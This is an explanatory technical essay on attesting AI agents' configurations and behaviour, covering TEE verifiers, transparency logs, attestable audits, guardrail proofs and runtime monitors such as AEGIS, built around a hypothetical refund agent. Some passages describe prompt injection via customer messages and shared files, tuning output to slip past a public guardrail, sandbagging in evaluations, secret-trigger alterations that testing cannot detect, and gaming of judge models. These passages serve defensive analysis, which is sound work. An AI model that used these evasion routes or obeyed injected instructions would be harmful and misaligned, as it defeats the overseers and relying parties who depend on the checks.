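The amount of code in a verifier is a risk in itself. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) explain that each kind of TEE has its own report format, so a verifier needs separate code for each. This code reads data that an attacker may have written. In current verifiers, a bug in the code for one rare platform can let an attacker take over the whole program and falsify verdicts about every platform. TrustMee runs each platform's code in a sandbox, where it can't affect the rest of the verifier. The signed verdict includes a hash of the code that examined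 the report, so the marketplace can decide whether to accept that code. For AMD reports, the sandbox adds less than three milliseconds if the verifier's main program, which runs outside the sandbox, helps with the cryptographic calculations. The sandbox limits the damage from a bug, but if the platform-specific code wrongly approves a report, the verdict is still wrong.

False reference values are harder to notice because every comparison succeeds. If the platform publishes the digest of a checker with a back door, the marketplace will find that the running checker matches. Anyone can examine the checker if the platform publishes its code, but cloud companies keep some of their software closed. Rezabek and colleagues give the example of a layer that Microsoft's cloud placed between the hypervisor and the customer's virtual machine. Until Microsoft released an open version, outsiders could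 not compute the layer's digest from source. An evaluator who has tested the refund agent is a better source of reference values for its configuration than the shop is.

Compromised build tools can produce a malicious program from clean source code. In 2020 attackers got into the build system of the software company SolarWinds and added a back door to a network management product. SolarWinds signed the result as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Both kinds of attestation would have measured that program correctly. The marketplace would have had a chance of detecting the back door only if somebody had rebuilt the program elsewhere and compared the results.

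### When the platform has a stake

The shop pays the platform and the marketplace doesn't, so the platform may lose a customer if it reports a mismatch or refuses to run an agent. A large cloud company probably wouldn't risk its reputation for one shop's fees, but it might be more lenient with a customer that brings in a tenth of its revenue. Without lying, it could check that customer's agents less often or leave a component out of the comparison. The marketplace can protect itself by setting the terms of the check.

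One company may be the operator, the platform and the model provider, as Anthropic is when it runs its own agents on its own service. In a software-only system, its attestation is then a signed self-report. A TEE adds the chip maker as an outside party, but the company, which has a motive to misreport, also has physical access to the machines. A certificate that the machine is in the company's own data centre doesn't reduce this risk, because the company controls access there.

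Separate companies can collude. If the shop chooses both the platform and the verifier, the marketplace can't tell whether either depends on the shop's business. The marketplace should at least run or choose the verifier.

Governments can order a platform to cooperate. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign a version of its phone software that would let the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after it found another way in. A similar order could require a hosting platform to change one customer's agent and sign a statement that nothing had changed, perhaps with a ban on telling anyone. A TEE would make this harder, because the altered software would have a different measurement. But Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, as are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so one government has power over both the usual chip makers and the largest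 cloud companies. A customer who chose a European platform would usually still depend on an American chip maker.

### How much an attestation should change one's mind

The marketplace can put these doubts into a formula. Let p be the chance, before any attestation, that the running configuration matches the declared one. Let t be the chance of receiving a valid attestation if it matches, and f the chance of receiving one if it doesn't. After a valid attestation, the chance of a match is:

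> posterior = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The value f covers all seven conditions because a failure in any one of them can let a false attestation through. The figures below are invented, with t set to 0.99.

| Evidence | Chance of a match if p = 0.9 | Chance of a match if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report that a dishonest operator would also make | 90% | 50% |
| Attestation with f = 0.2 | 97.8% | 83.2% |
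| Attestation with f = 0.01 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The self-report doesn't change the estimated chance of a mismatch because t and f are equal. If the marketplace already trusts the shop, a mediocre attestation works nearly as well as a good one. If the shop is unknown, the chance of a mismatch is about one in six after a mediocre attestation and one in a hundred after a good one.

If each of the seven conditions had an independent 1% chance of failing in a way that let a false attestation through, f would be 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8%. For the unknown shop, the chance of a match would then be 93.6%. That figure may be too high, because a dishonest operator can look for a platform or chip with a known weakness. Repeating the check doesn't necessarily help, because someone with a stolen key can sign every report.

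A missing attestation can also be evidence. With p = 0.9, t = 0.99 and f = 0.01, the chance of a match falls from 90% to about 8% if no valid attestation arrives. This assumes that honest operators can almost always provide one. As long as the large hosting services don't offer signed statements of configuration, t is close to zero for most operators, and a missing attestation is very weak evidence.

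### Three positions on whom to trust

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can prove that an agent's answers went through a certain guardrail without revealing the agent. The method relies on the cloud provider that the developer already uses. A public program containing the guardrail starts in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which measures the program. The program then loads the developer's private agent and passes every input and output through the guardrail. On request, the enclave signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the question and answer.

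Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing key. Their best argument is that the agent already depends on Amazon, so the proof adds no new party to trust. They also doubt that people on many different platforms could agree on an outside auditor. The system is practical. Answers took 25% to 38% longer, and the signature added a tenth of a second. The cost of the machine rose from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents. In tests, the verifier detected every change to the guardrail's code, the signed document or the answer. But all the simulated attacks came from the developer, so the tests didn't cover a dishonest Amazon. The developer also chooses the provider, and although the refund shop may be comfortable with Amazon, a marketplace that competes with Amazon's own may not be.

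Grigor and colleagues treat whoever hosts the agent as the main adversary. They cite the incidents of developers impersonating their own agents and the lack of protection on existing platforms. Four of the seven platforms for "autonomous" agents they compared left the operator in full control of what the agent did. Reputation doesn't help much against an anonymous developer who can disappear with the money. If the proof doesn't depend on the host, the marketplace doesn't need to know who the host is, and the agent can move to another host without losing its identity.

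VET still relies on the notary and the model provider, as its theorem about combined proofs shows. Grigor and colleagues add that their scheme doesn't yet prove when an output was made, so a host could present an old one as new. They suggest fixing this with trusted timestamps or public random numbers. If the provider also hosts the agent, a notarised transcript only shows an exchange between the company's own systems.

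Imamura prefers a neutral host, arguing that nobody with a reason to cheat should have physical access to the machine, because TEE.fail has put in doubt the theory that a TEE keeps out the machine's owner. The advice is about machines that build and audit secret programs. A developer who hosts them could forge a clean audit, and a rival could steal the source code. By the same reasoning, neither the shop nor the marketplace should own the refund agent's server, because each would gain from a false answer about a disputed refund.

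Imamura considers cloud providers natural candidates if they are neutral. The marketplace might therefore choose the same company as Jin and colleagues would, but only after checking whether that company had a stake. Amazon and Google, for example, are both investors in Anthropic, so neither is an obvious neutral host for a dispute about one of Anthropic's models.

For ordinary refunds, attestation from the cloud provider already in use is good enough, and insisting on stronger assurance would probably mean getting no attestation at all. A neutral host is worth arranging when the operator would otherwise keep the hardware in its own building. Host-independent proofs make most sense when the host is unknown, or when so much money is at stake that no company's reputation is enough assurance.

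### Lessons from certificate authorities

Similarly, when a web browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the bank's public key. The bank, not its customer, pays the authority, and browsers accept certificates from many authorities.

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, one of which was used to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 people, most of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but didn't disclose it. The public learned of it at the end of August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning. Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September. Its business depended entirely on its reputation, but that didn't make it disclose the break-in, because silence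 protected its reputation until the public found out. A platform that lost control of a signing key would face the same temptation to stay silent.

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency. An authority submits each certificate to public logs, which return a signed promise to list it. Since 2018 the Chrome browser has required such promises for new certificates. An intruder can still issue a false certificate for a bank, but Chrome will reject it unless it has been submitted to the logs, where the bank can see it. In 2015 Google found through the logs that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. Chrome didn't completely stop trusting Symantec's certificates until 2018, because so many websites used them. Relying parties might find it just as hard to stop trusting a dominant cloud company.

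A log is useful only if somebody reads it. From February 2024, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without the company's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs such logs itself, didn't notice until September 2025.

### Logs, rebuilding, several verifiers and audits

For agents, the platform could log the measurement of every version of its checker and the root of every approved configuration. The marketplace would reject any report whose values weren't in the log. To deceive even the marketplace alone, the platform would have to list the dishonest checker publicly, where others could question it. Salted roots would keep the shop's prompt secret. Imamura describes a proposal of this kind, a Code Transparency Service, which records signed claims about source code, builds and reviews. Logging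 a claim doesn't verify it. The log's operator could also show different lists to different readers, so independent organisations should regularly compare and sign its current state.

If builds are reproducible, so that the same source code always gives an identical program, the marketplace or a researcher it trusts can rebuild the program and confirm that the logged measurement matches the published source. This removes the need to trust the platform's build machines, but somebody still has to rebuild the program and read the code. The check also fails if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, because they will all produce the same bad program. Building with a second, unrelated set of tools makes this failure much less likely.

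Reproducible builds also make it easier to recover from a flaw in a TEE. When the TEE's maker withdraws its approval of the old firmware, the build certificates that Imamura proposes become invalid, and the builder has to run again on repaired machines. If the new program is identical to the old one, the platform only needs a new certificate. Otherwise, it also has to reinstall every running copy.

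Several verifiers protect against one verifier's mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of two verifiers has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a bad report because of its own bugs, and that there is a 1% chance of a forged hardware report that neither can detect:

> one verifier: f = 1 − 0.99 · 0.95 ≈ 6.0%
>
> two verifiers that must agree: f = 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.05² ≈ 1.2%

Adding verifiers can't bring f below 1%, because they all examine the same signature. Two verifiers that use the same open-source library may also share its bugs, in which case the second adds almost nothing. To get f below 1%, the marketplace would need a different kind of evidence, such as reports from chips by two different makers, or a TEE together with a notarised transcript.

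Outside auditors can find faults that no digest reveals. Meta hired two companies to examine its service for WhatsApp. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on it and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. NCC Group (2025) worked mainly from the source code and also examined the public records of system images and prompts. The two reports list 49 vulnerabilities in total, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. These findings support hiring auditors, but audits are not enough on their own, since Trail of Bits missed the relay attack. An audit also describes the system at only one time, and Meta was paying these auditors.

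Large customers have their own motive to audit chips. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of new TDX features that Google, which rents out machines with Intel's TDX, worked on with Intel in 2025. A cloud provider has good reason to look hard for flaws in the chip, because they would hurt it, but less reason to look for ways a cloud provider could cheat. Audits can also run inside a TEE, so that a developer can't falsify the result.

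Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It combines most of these measures, and Apple has almost every role, since it designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers. A user's phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software from a public log can read it. Apple publishes the software images, provides tools for researchers to run them on their own computers, and offers up to a million dollars for reports of serious flaws. Requests travel through another company's relay, which makes it hard for Apple to send one person's data to a tampered server. Apple inspects the server hardware before use while an outside observer monitors the process.

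These measures make a secret change to the software much riskier for Apple. They provide less assurance about the hardware, because Apple itself certifies the servers' keys. If Apple certified a key that it held outside a genuine server, a phone could send its data to the machine holding that key, and the log would still list only legitimate software.

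## What a matching configuration says about behaviour

If the platform is honest, the chip is sound, and the refund agent's running configuration matches the declared one, the marketplace knows which agent it is dealing with, but not whether that agent handles refunds well.

The shop may have written a bad prompt. If it meant to allow refunds of 100 dollars per order but wrote "per request", a customer with a 500-dollar order could get everything back by asking five times. Each time, the platform would find the digest it expected and sign a correct statement. Even with a good prompt, the model might believe a customer who writes that a staff member has already approved a 400-dollar refund. The message is data, so no digest changes. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, planted instructions still succeeded about half the time with the configuration check switched on. Otsuka and colleagues point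 out that one model can also give different answers to the same input, so proof of what an agent is can't guarantee its behaviour.

### From digests to properties

Researchers saw this problem before there were AI agents to attest. In 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble argued in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that a party asking for attestation is rarely interested in a machine's exact configuration. It wants to know whether the machine has certain properties, such as keeping programs strictly apart. Imamura sums up the argument by saying that a digest only identifies a program.

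Sadeghi and Stüble also worried that a film distributor, which can't examine every operating system at every patch level, would probably approve a few common ones and shut out Linux. A marketplace could similarly shut out agents by approving only the model it had tested. Every update would also need a new approval. Chen, Landfermann and colleagues (2006), in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, add that the number of possible configurations grows exponentially with the number of patches and software versions.

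Their remedy, property-based attestation, relies on a third party that both sides trust. This party examines the configuration with digest d and certifies that it has property P:

> certificate = Sign_T(d, P)

The relying party asks for P and accepts any machine whose measured digest appears in a valid certificate for P. The relying party doesn't have to learn d. In one of Sadeghi and Stüble's designs, the security chip compares the digests itself and signs only P and the nonce. In another, the third party publishes a list of digests of configurations that have P, and the machine proves cryptographically that its digest is on the list without revealing which one it is.

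For the refund agent, P could be "pays at most 100 dollars per order". An evaluator might certify the shop's current configuration, next month's version with a newer model, and a competitor's agent, and the marketplace would accept all three.

Finding out whether a configuration has P is the difficult part. Chen and colleagues list three ways to do it. Somebody can analyse the code, a trusted program can watch the machine and hold it to the expected behaviour, or the relying party can accept another organisation's word. Sadeghi and Stüble considered automatic analysis a long-term hope, because companies couldn't yet specify formally what they wanted. Language models have made analysis harder. A programmer can prove that a short guardrail enforces the refund limit by keeping a running total for each order, but no comparable method exists for a large model that reads the limit in a prompt.

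### Proof that a guardrail ran

The shop could therefore put the limit in a guardrail and prove that the guardrail was running. Jin and colleagues designed Proof-of-Guardrail to do this. The enclave's signature covers the question, the answer and the public program that contains the guardrail. It leaves out the developer's private agent, so the prompt stays secret. All the agent's calls to its language model go through a relay in the public program, where the guardrail inspects inputs, tool calls and answers.

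Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running as a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. Most of the overhead came from having to keep the entire system in the enclave's memory. The verifier detected all 210 simulated changes: 10 to the guardrail's code, 100 to the signed document and 100 to the answer.

The guardrails themselves performed much worse. One was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and the other was Loki, a program that checks factual claims by searching the web.

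| Guardrail and verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3: safe | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Llama Guard 3: unsafe | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Loki: not factual | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Loki: factual | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Precision is the share of a guardrail's verdicts that are right, recall is the share of the relevant cases that it finds, and F1 combines the two:

> F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

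Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. Every unsafe answer it missed could have come with a valid proof.

For this reason, Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise the method as proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and practise against a private copy until harmful answers get through. A financial news agent could then give misleading advice with a valid proof attached. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the measured program to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only text such as prompts in the private part, because text can't run commands inside the enclave.

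Two details of the trial weaken the proof further. Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service, so the enclave could prove where it sent the text for checking, but not which model judged it. In the chatbot version, the signature covered only the answer, so a developer could take a genuine "Yes, that is safe" and present it as the answer to a different question.

A guardrail made of exact rules avoids the accuracy problem. The refund agent's card rule compares two card numbers and does so correctly every time. But it can't determine whether a customer's story about a broken vase is true, so that decision is left to the model.

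### Audits of secret programs

Anyone can read a public guardrail, but the shop may want to keep its joining code secret. Imamura's scheme, described earlier, covers this case with two certificates, one from an attestable build and one from an attestable audit, both run in TEEs. *Kettle* (2026) presents another system for attestable builds and compares them with reproducible ones. An outsider has to repeat a reproducible build to check it, but can check an attestable build from a signature and a few digests, which is much less work but requires trust in the TEE. Kettle's own releases are reproducible, so a sceptic can at least rebuild Kettle itself.

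In Imamura's scheme, the two certificates and the running machine's report contain these values:

> build certificate: H(S), H(G), m_B
>
> audit certificate: H(S), H(G), H(X), audit settings, verdict
>
> running machine: m

S is the secret source code, G is the build settings, and m_B is the measurement of the finished program. X is private material that the auditor may need, such as a mathematical proof about the code. The verifier compares the source digests and the measurements, and checks that H(G) is the same in both certificates. It also computes the builder's and auditor's measurements from their public releases.

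If the shop presents an audit of a different, cleaner program, the two values of H(S) differ. If it audits one program and runs another, m differs from m_B. The certificates don't need a nonce because they describe finished work, and only m has to be fresh. Code outside the built program can still change unnoticed. For example, if the program loads a library from the machine it runs on, someone can replace that library without changing m_B.

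The strength of the verdict depends on the audit. A proof checker can establish that the code satisfies a stated specification, but a fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of odd inputs, can show only that no failure was found in the time available. Imamura's trial produced real audit certificates for Python code but did not link them to a running machine.

The developer also chooses which certificates to show. Suppose an agent passes a test in only 30% of runs because its answers vary. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, and the developer can show only that result. If relying parties prescribe the audit settings, as Imamura advises, the developer can't pick an easy test but can still repeat a hard one. To prevent that, the auditor would have to log each run publicly before it started, so that readers could see which results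 were missing.

Imamura's scheme works equally well when S is a configuration file or a model's weights instead of source code, and then there is nothing to build. The shop could submit the refund agent's manifest, and the audit could be a set of test conversations.

### Audits of models

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes such a scheme for language models. The scheme lets a company prove a model's test score while keeping the model secret, and lets users confirm that the model answering them is the one with that score.

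1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the TEE, its provider uploads it in encrypted form to a TEE that makes a smaller, quantised version and signs a report linking the two digests.
2. **Audit.** The provider uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed report in a transparency log. The report links the digests of the model, the program and the questions to the score.
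3. **Use.** A TEE that serves customers fetches this report, hashes the model it has loaded and stops if the digest is wrong. With each answer it signs a statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the score.

The provider never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the weights.

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in a Nitro Enclave on 500 questions from each of three tests. It was slow because the enclave couldn't use a graphics processor.

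| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Graphics processor, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues report that running on an ordinary processor without the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as running on a graphics processor. The enclave multiplies that by another 2.2, to about 48 times. They expect a version with a protected graphics processor to reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

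Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues have since built a system, described in *PAL\*M* (2026), that can attest evaluations, training and chat sessions using such a processor, an NVIDIA H100, alongside an Intel TDX machine. It added less than 11% overhead to common operations. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so the system hashes each record as the program reads it from disk. Training programs usually read records at random, so the system uses a kind of hash that comes out the same whatever the order.

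The preparation step is the weak point of Schnabl and colleagues' design. They suggest that a provider could audit the small version, deploy the full model, and treat the audit as a valid approximation. Their results are evidence against this, because the two versions differed by 7.5 percentage points on the knowledge test. Some of that gap may come from other settings, but a customer can't tell how much. A signed link between two digests proves that one model came from the other, but it doesn't show that they behave alike.

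The score also covers only the model, whereas the refund agent adds a prompt, tools and a guardrail. In Huyut's simulated bank, the best model in one harness was the worst in another. The test report is useful to the marketplace only if it contains the root digest of the whole configuration.

### When a test result applies to the deployed agent

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* splits every test result into two claims: that a configuration had a certain property when somebody tested it, and that people using the agent now are reaching that configuration. The second claim often fails without anyone noticing. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with users, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The model's name didn't change, so researchers who had tested it the week before couldn't tell whether their findings still held.

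*Referential Security* analysed 69,600 observations of `system_fingerprint`, a field in OpenAI's replies, for six model names over two months. None of the names, including the dated ones, stayed stable enough to identify a configuration.

The marketplace might try to do without attestation and simply test the deployed agent again. Su and colleagues prove a limit on what this can achieve. Let ε be the average difference between the answers of the original and the altered agent on ordinary requests, where 0 means that they answer alike and 1 that their answers never coincide. For any test that looks at N answers:

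> | P(alarm if altered) − P(alarm if original) | ≤ N · ε

If ε is 1 in 10,000, a test with 200 requests is at most 2 percentage points more likely to flag the altered agent than the original. If the alteration takes effect only on a secret trigger that ordinary requests never contain, ε is zero and no number of tests will detect it.

A more capable judge doesn't help either. Simple scoring rules accepted 88.6% of the answers from altered agents, while the language model GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%, because most of these answers were correct and GPT-5-nano was better at recognising that. When Su and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering, it flagged 54.0% of the original agent's answers and 52.6% of those from the agent with an altered prompt. GPT-5-nano is now an old, small model, but the limit applies to any judge that sees only the answers.

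Attestation can establish the second claim directly. For the refund agent, the check could go like this.

1. The shop gives an evaluator the full manifest, and the evaluator computes its root d.
2. The evaluator runs 1,000 test conversations with exactly this configuration. The agent handles all of them correctly.
3. The evaluator signs a report that contains d, the digest of the test set, the result and the date.
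4. The marketplace sends the platform a nonce and receives a signed statement of the running root.
5. It checks both signatures, confirms that the two roots are equal and looks at which components the platform compared.

If the roots are equal, the marketplace can treat the 1,000 conversations as evidence about the agent it is dealing with. Later events affect that evidence in different ways.

| Event after the test | Do the roots match? | Does the result still apply? |
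|---|---|---|
| Somebody raises the refund limit | No | No |
| The shop corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt | No | Probably, but the evaluator has to confirm it |
| The model provider changes the weights behind a dated name | Yes | Not necessarily, because the root covers only the name |
| Customers discover a trick that the test didn't include | Yes | Yes, but it gives no information about the trick |

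The last row is the most important for a payment system. Suppose none of the 1,000 conversations involved a customer who asked for several refunds on one order. The test would have missed the "per request" mistake in the prompt, and the marketplace would have an agent that pays out 500 dollars despite a perfect score and a perfect match. Attestation can prove which test the evaluator used if the report includes the test's digest, but a person still has to read the test and decide whether it was any good.

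Even a good test leaves room for failures. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* gives a formula for spot checks, by which 1,000 passes without a failure mean, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails on at most 0.3% of similar requests. At that rate, an agent that gives 40 answers a minute could make about 170 mistakes a day. That limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and a customer who wants free money will look for unusual ones. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately do badly in evaluations, and a model could as easily behave better than usual. Its configuration would be the same during the test and in normal use, so the roots would match.

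### Observed behaviour against declared limits

Since no test covers everything, several groups compare what an agent does with what its operator has declared. The earliest point for such a comparison is before the agent runs. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load for a task. It sorts capabilities into 29 types, such as network access or the use of passwords. D is the set that a skill declares, and A is the set found in its code and instructions:

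> undisclosed capabilities = A \ D
>
> declared but absent capabilities = D \ A

If the shop installed a parcel-tracking skill that declared only network access but also read stored passwords, the password access would appear in the first set. The method shows what a skill could do, but not how the model will use it.

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a separate project from the AgenTrust that publishes TRACE. AgentTrust reads an agent's card and generates three kinds of test message. For the refund agent, these could be a request to refund a damaged order, a request to write a job application, and a near miss such as "How many refunds did you pay last month?" The near misses matter most because agents tend to overstep their role when a request uses the same vocabulary as their real work.

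A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1. If the agent's internal records are available, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent called. It halves the score if the agent used a declared tool for a request it should have refused, and sets the agent's whole score to zero if the agent called an undeclared tool even once. Checking the tool calls can expose an agent that refuses a request after calling an undeclared tool, which nobody could see from the text. It also catches an agent that answers from memory when it should look something up.

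Red Hat gives no figures for how often AgentTrust is right. It concedes that a language model judging another may share its blind spots, and that an agent could learn to write answers that the judge rates highly. The tests consist of single messages, so they would miss an agent that gives in to a customer's pressure over ten messages. If the agent's own software writes the tool records, a dishonest operator could leave out the undeclared tool.

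*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system built for scientific computing clusters that monitors agents during real work. Many users share a cluster's machines and storage, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a shared data file. An agent with valid permissions may read the instruction and send research data out through its normal connection to a language model, while its identity and configuration remain correct.

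1. A signed profile lists what the agent may do, including which files it may open, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may start and how much data it may send.
2. A collector in each machine's operating system records the agent's actions and sends a signed summary every second.
3. A central verifier compares the summaries with the profile. It also looks for pairs of agents in which one writes to a file and the other reads it soon afterwards, since they may be passing data along.
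4. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts it off from shared storage, suspends it, or ends the job and withdraws its credentials.

This is the second of Chen and colleagues' three ways, in which a trusted program enforces the machine's expected behaviour. Li and colleagues call it behavioural attestation because the signed evidence describes actions instead of software.

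AEGIS detected all four types of attack in three trials each, about half a second after the attack. The verifier used less than 0.06% of the processor's time. The collector slowed file reads by 28% in a test that did nothing else, but it would slow ordinary jobs much less. Six harmless workflows, with 42 actions in total, set off no alarms. That is a small sample, and even a false alarm rate of 7% per action would produce no alarms one time in twenty.

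The detection rate is also less general than it sounds. Li and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the checks, and when they switched off any one of four checks, only the matching attack got through. Without the check for known attack phrases, which is off by default, AEGIS missed one attack in four. The attacks sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. In three of the four cases, this was as much as the same attack sent in total in a controlled run, so AEGIS probably raised the alarm after the data had gone. Detection within half a second is still useful against an attacker who wants to copy terabytes, but it is too late to stop a refund, which takes a single request.

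AEGIS also monitors only files, programs, addresses and amounts of data. It would detect the refund agent contacting an advertiser, but it can't read an encrypted request to the payment company, so it couldn't distinguish a 90-dollar refund from a 900-dollar one. To enforce the limit, the shop needs a gateway that reads each refund request and blocks any that are too large before any money is sent.

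| Approach | What it compares | What it adds to a configuration check | What the relying party must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Behavioral Integrity Verification* | A skill's declared capabilities with those in its code and instructions | Finds undisclosed capabilities before the agent uses them | The analysis and its list of capability types |
| AgentTrust | The agent card with answers and tool calls during tests | Finds agents that overstep their declared role | The judge model, the tool records and the choice of tests |
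| AEGIS | A profile of permitted actions with actions during real work | Detects violations on inputs that nobody tested | The profile, the operating system, the collector, the verifier and the job scheduler |

All three depend on a good declaration. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if a profile leaves something out or allows too much, an action in that gap doesn't count as a violation. AEGIS can have a language model write the profile from a description of the agent's task, which saves work but adds another component that can make mistakes. Li and colleagues recommend that a person review the profile when the stakes are high.

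Outsiders also need configuration attestation to rely on these methods. An AgentTrust score for version 3 of the refund agent is no evidence about version 4, so a partner has to know which version is running. If a marketplace is told that a monitor found no violations, it needs to know that the monitor was running with the agreed profile and that the shop hadn't altered it. The platform can measure the monitor and its profile the same way it measures the agent.
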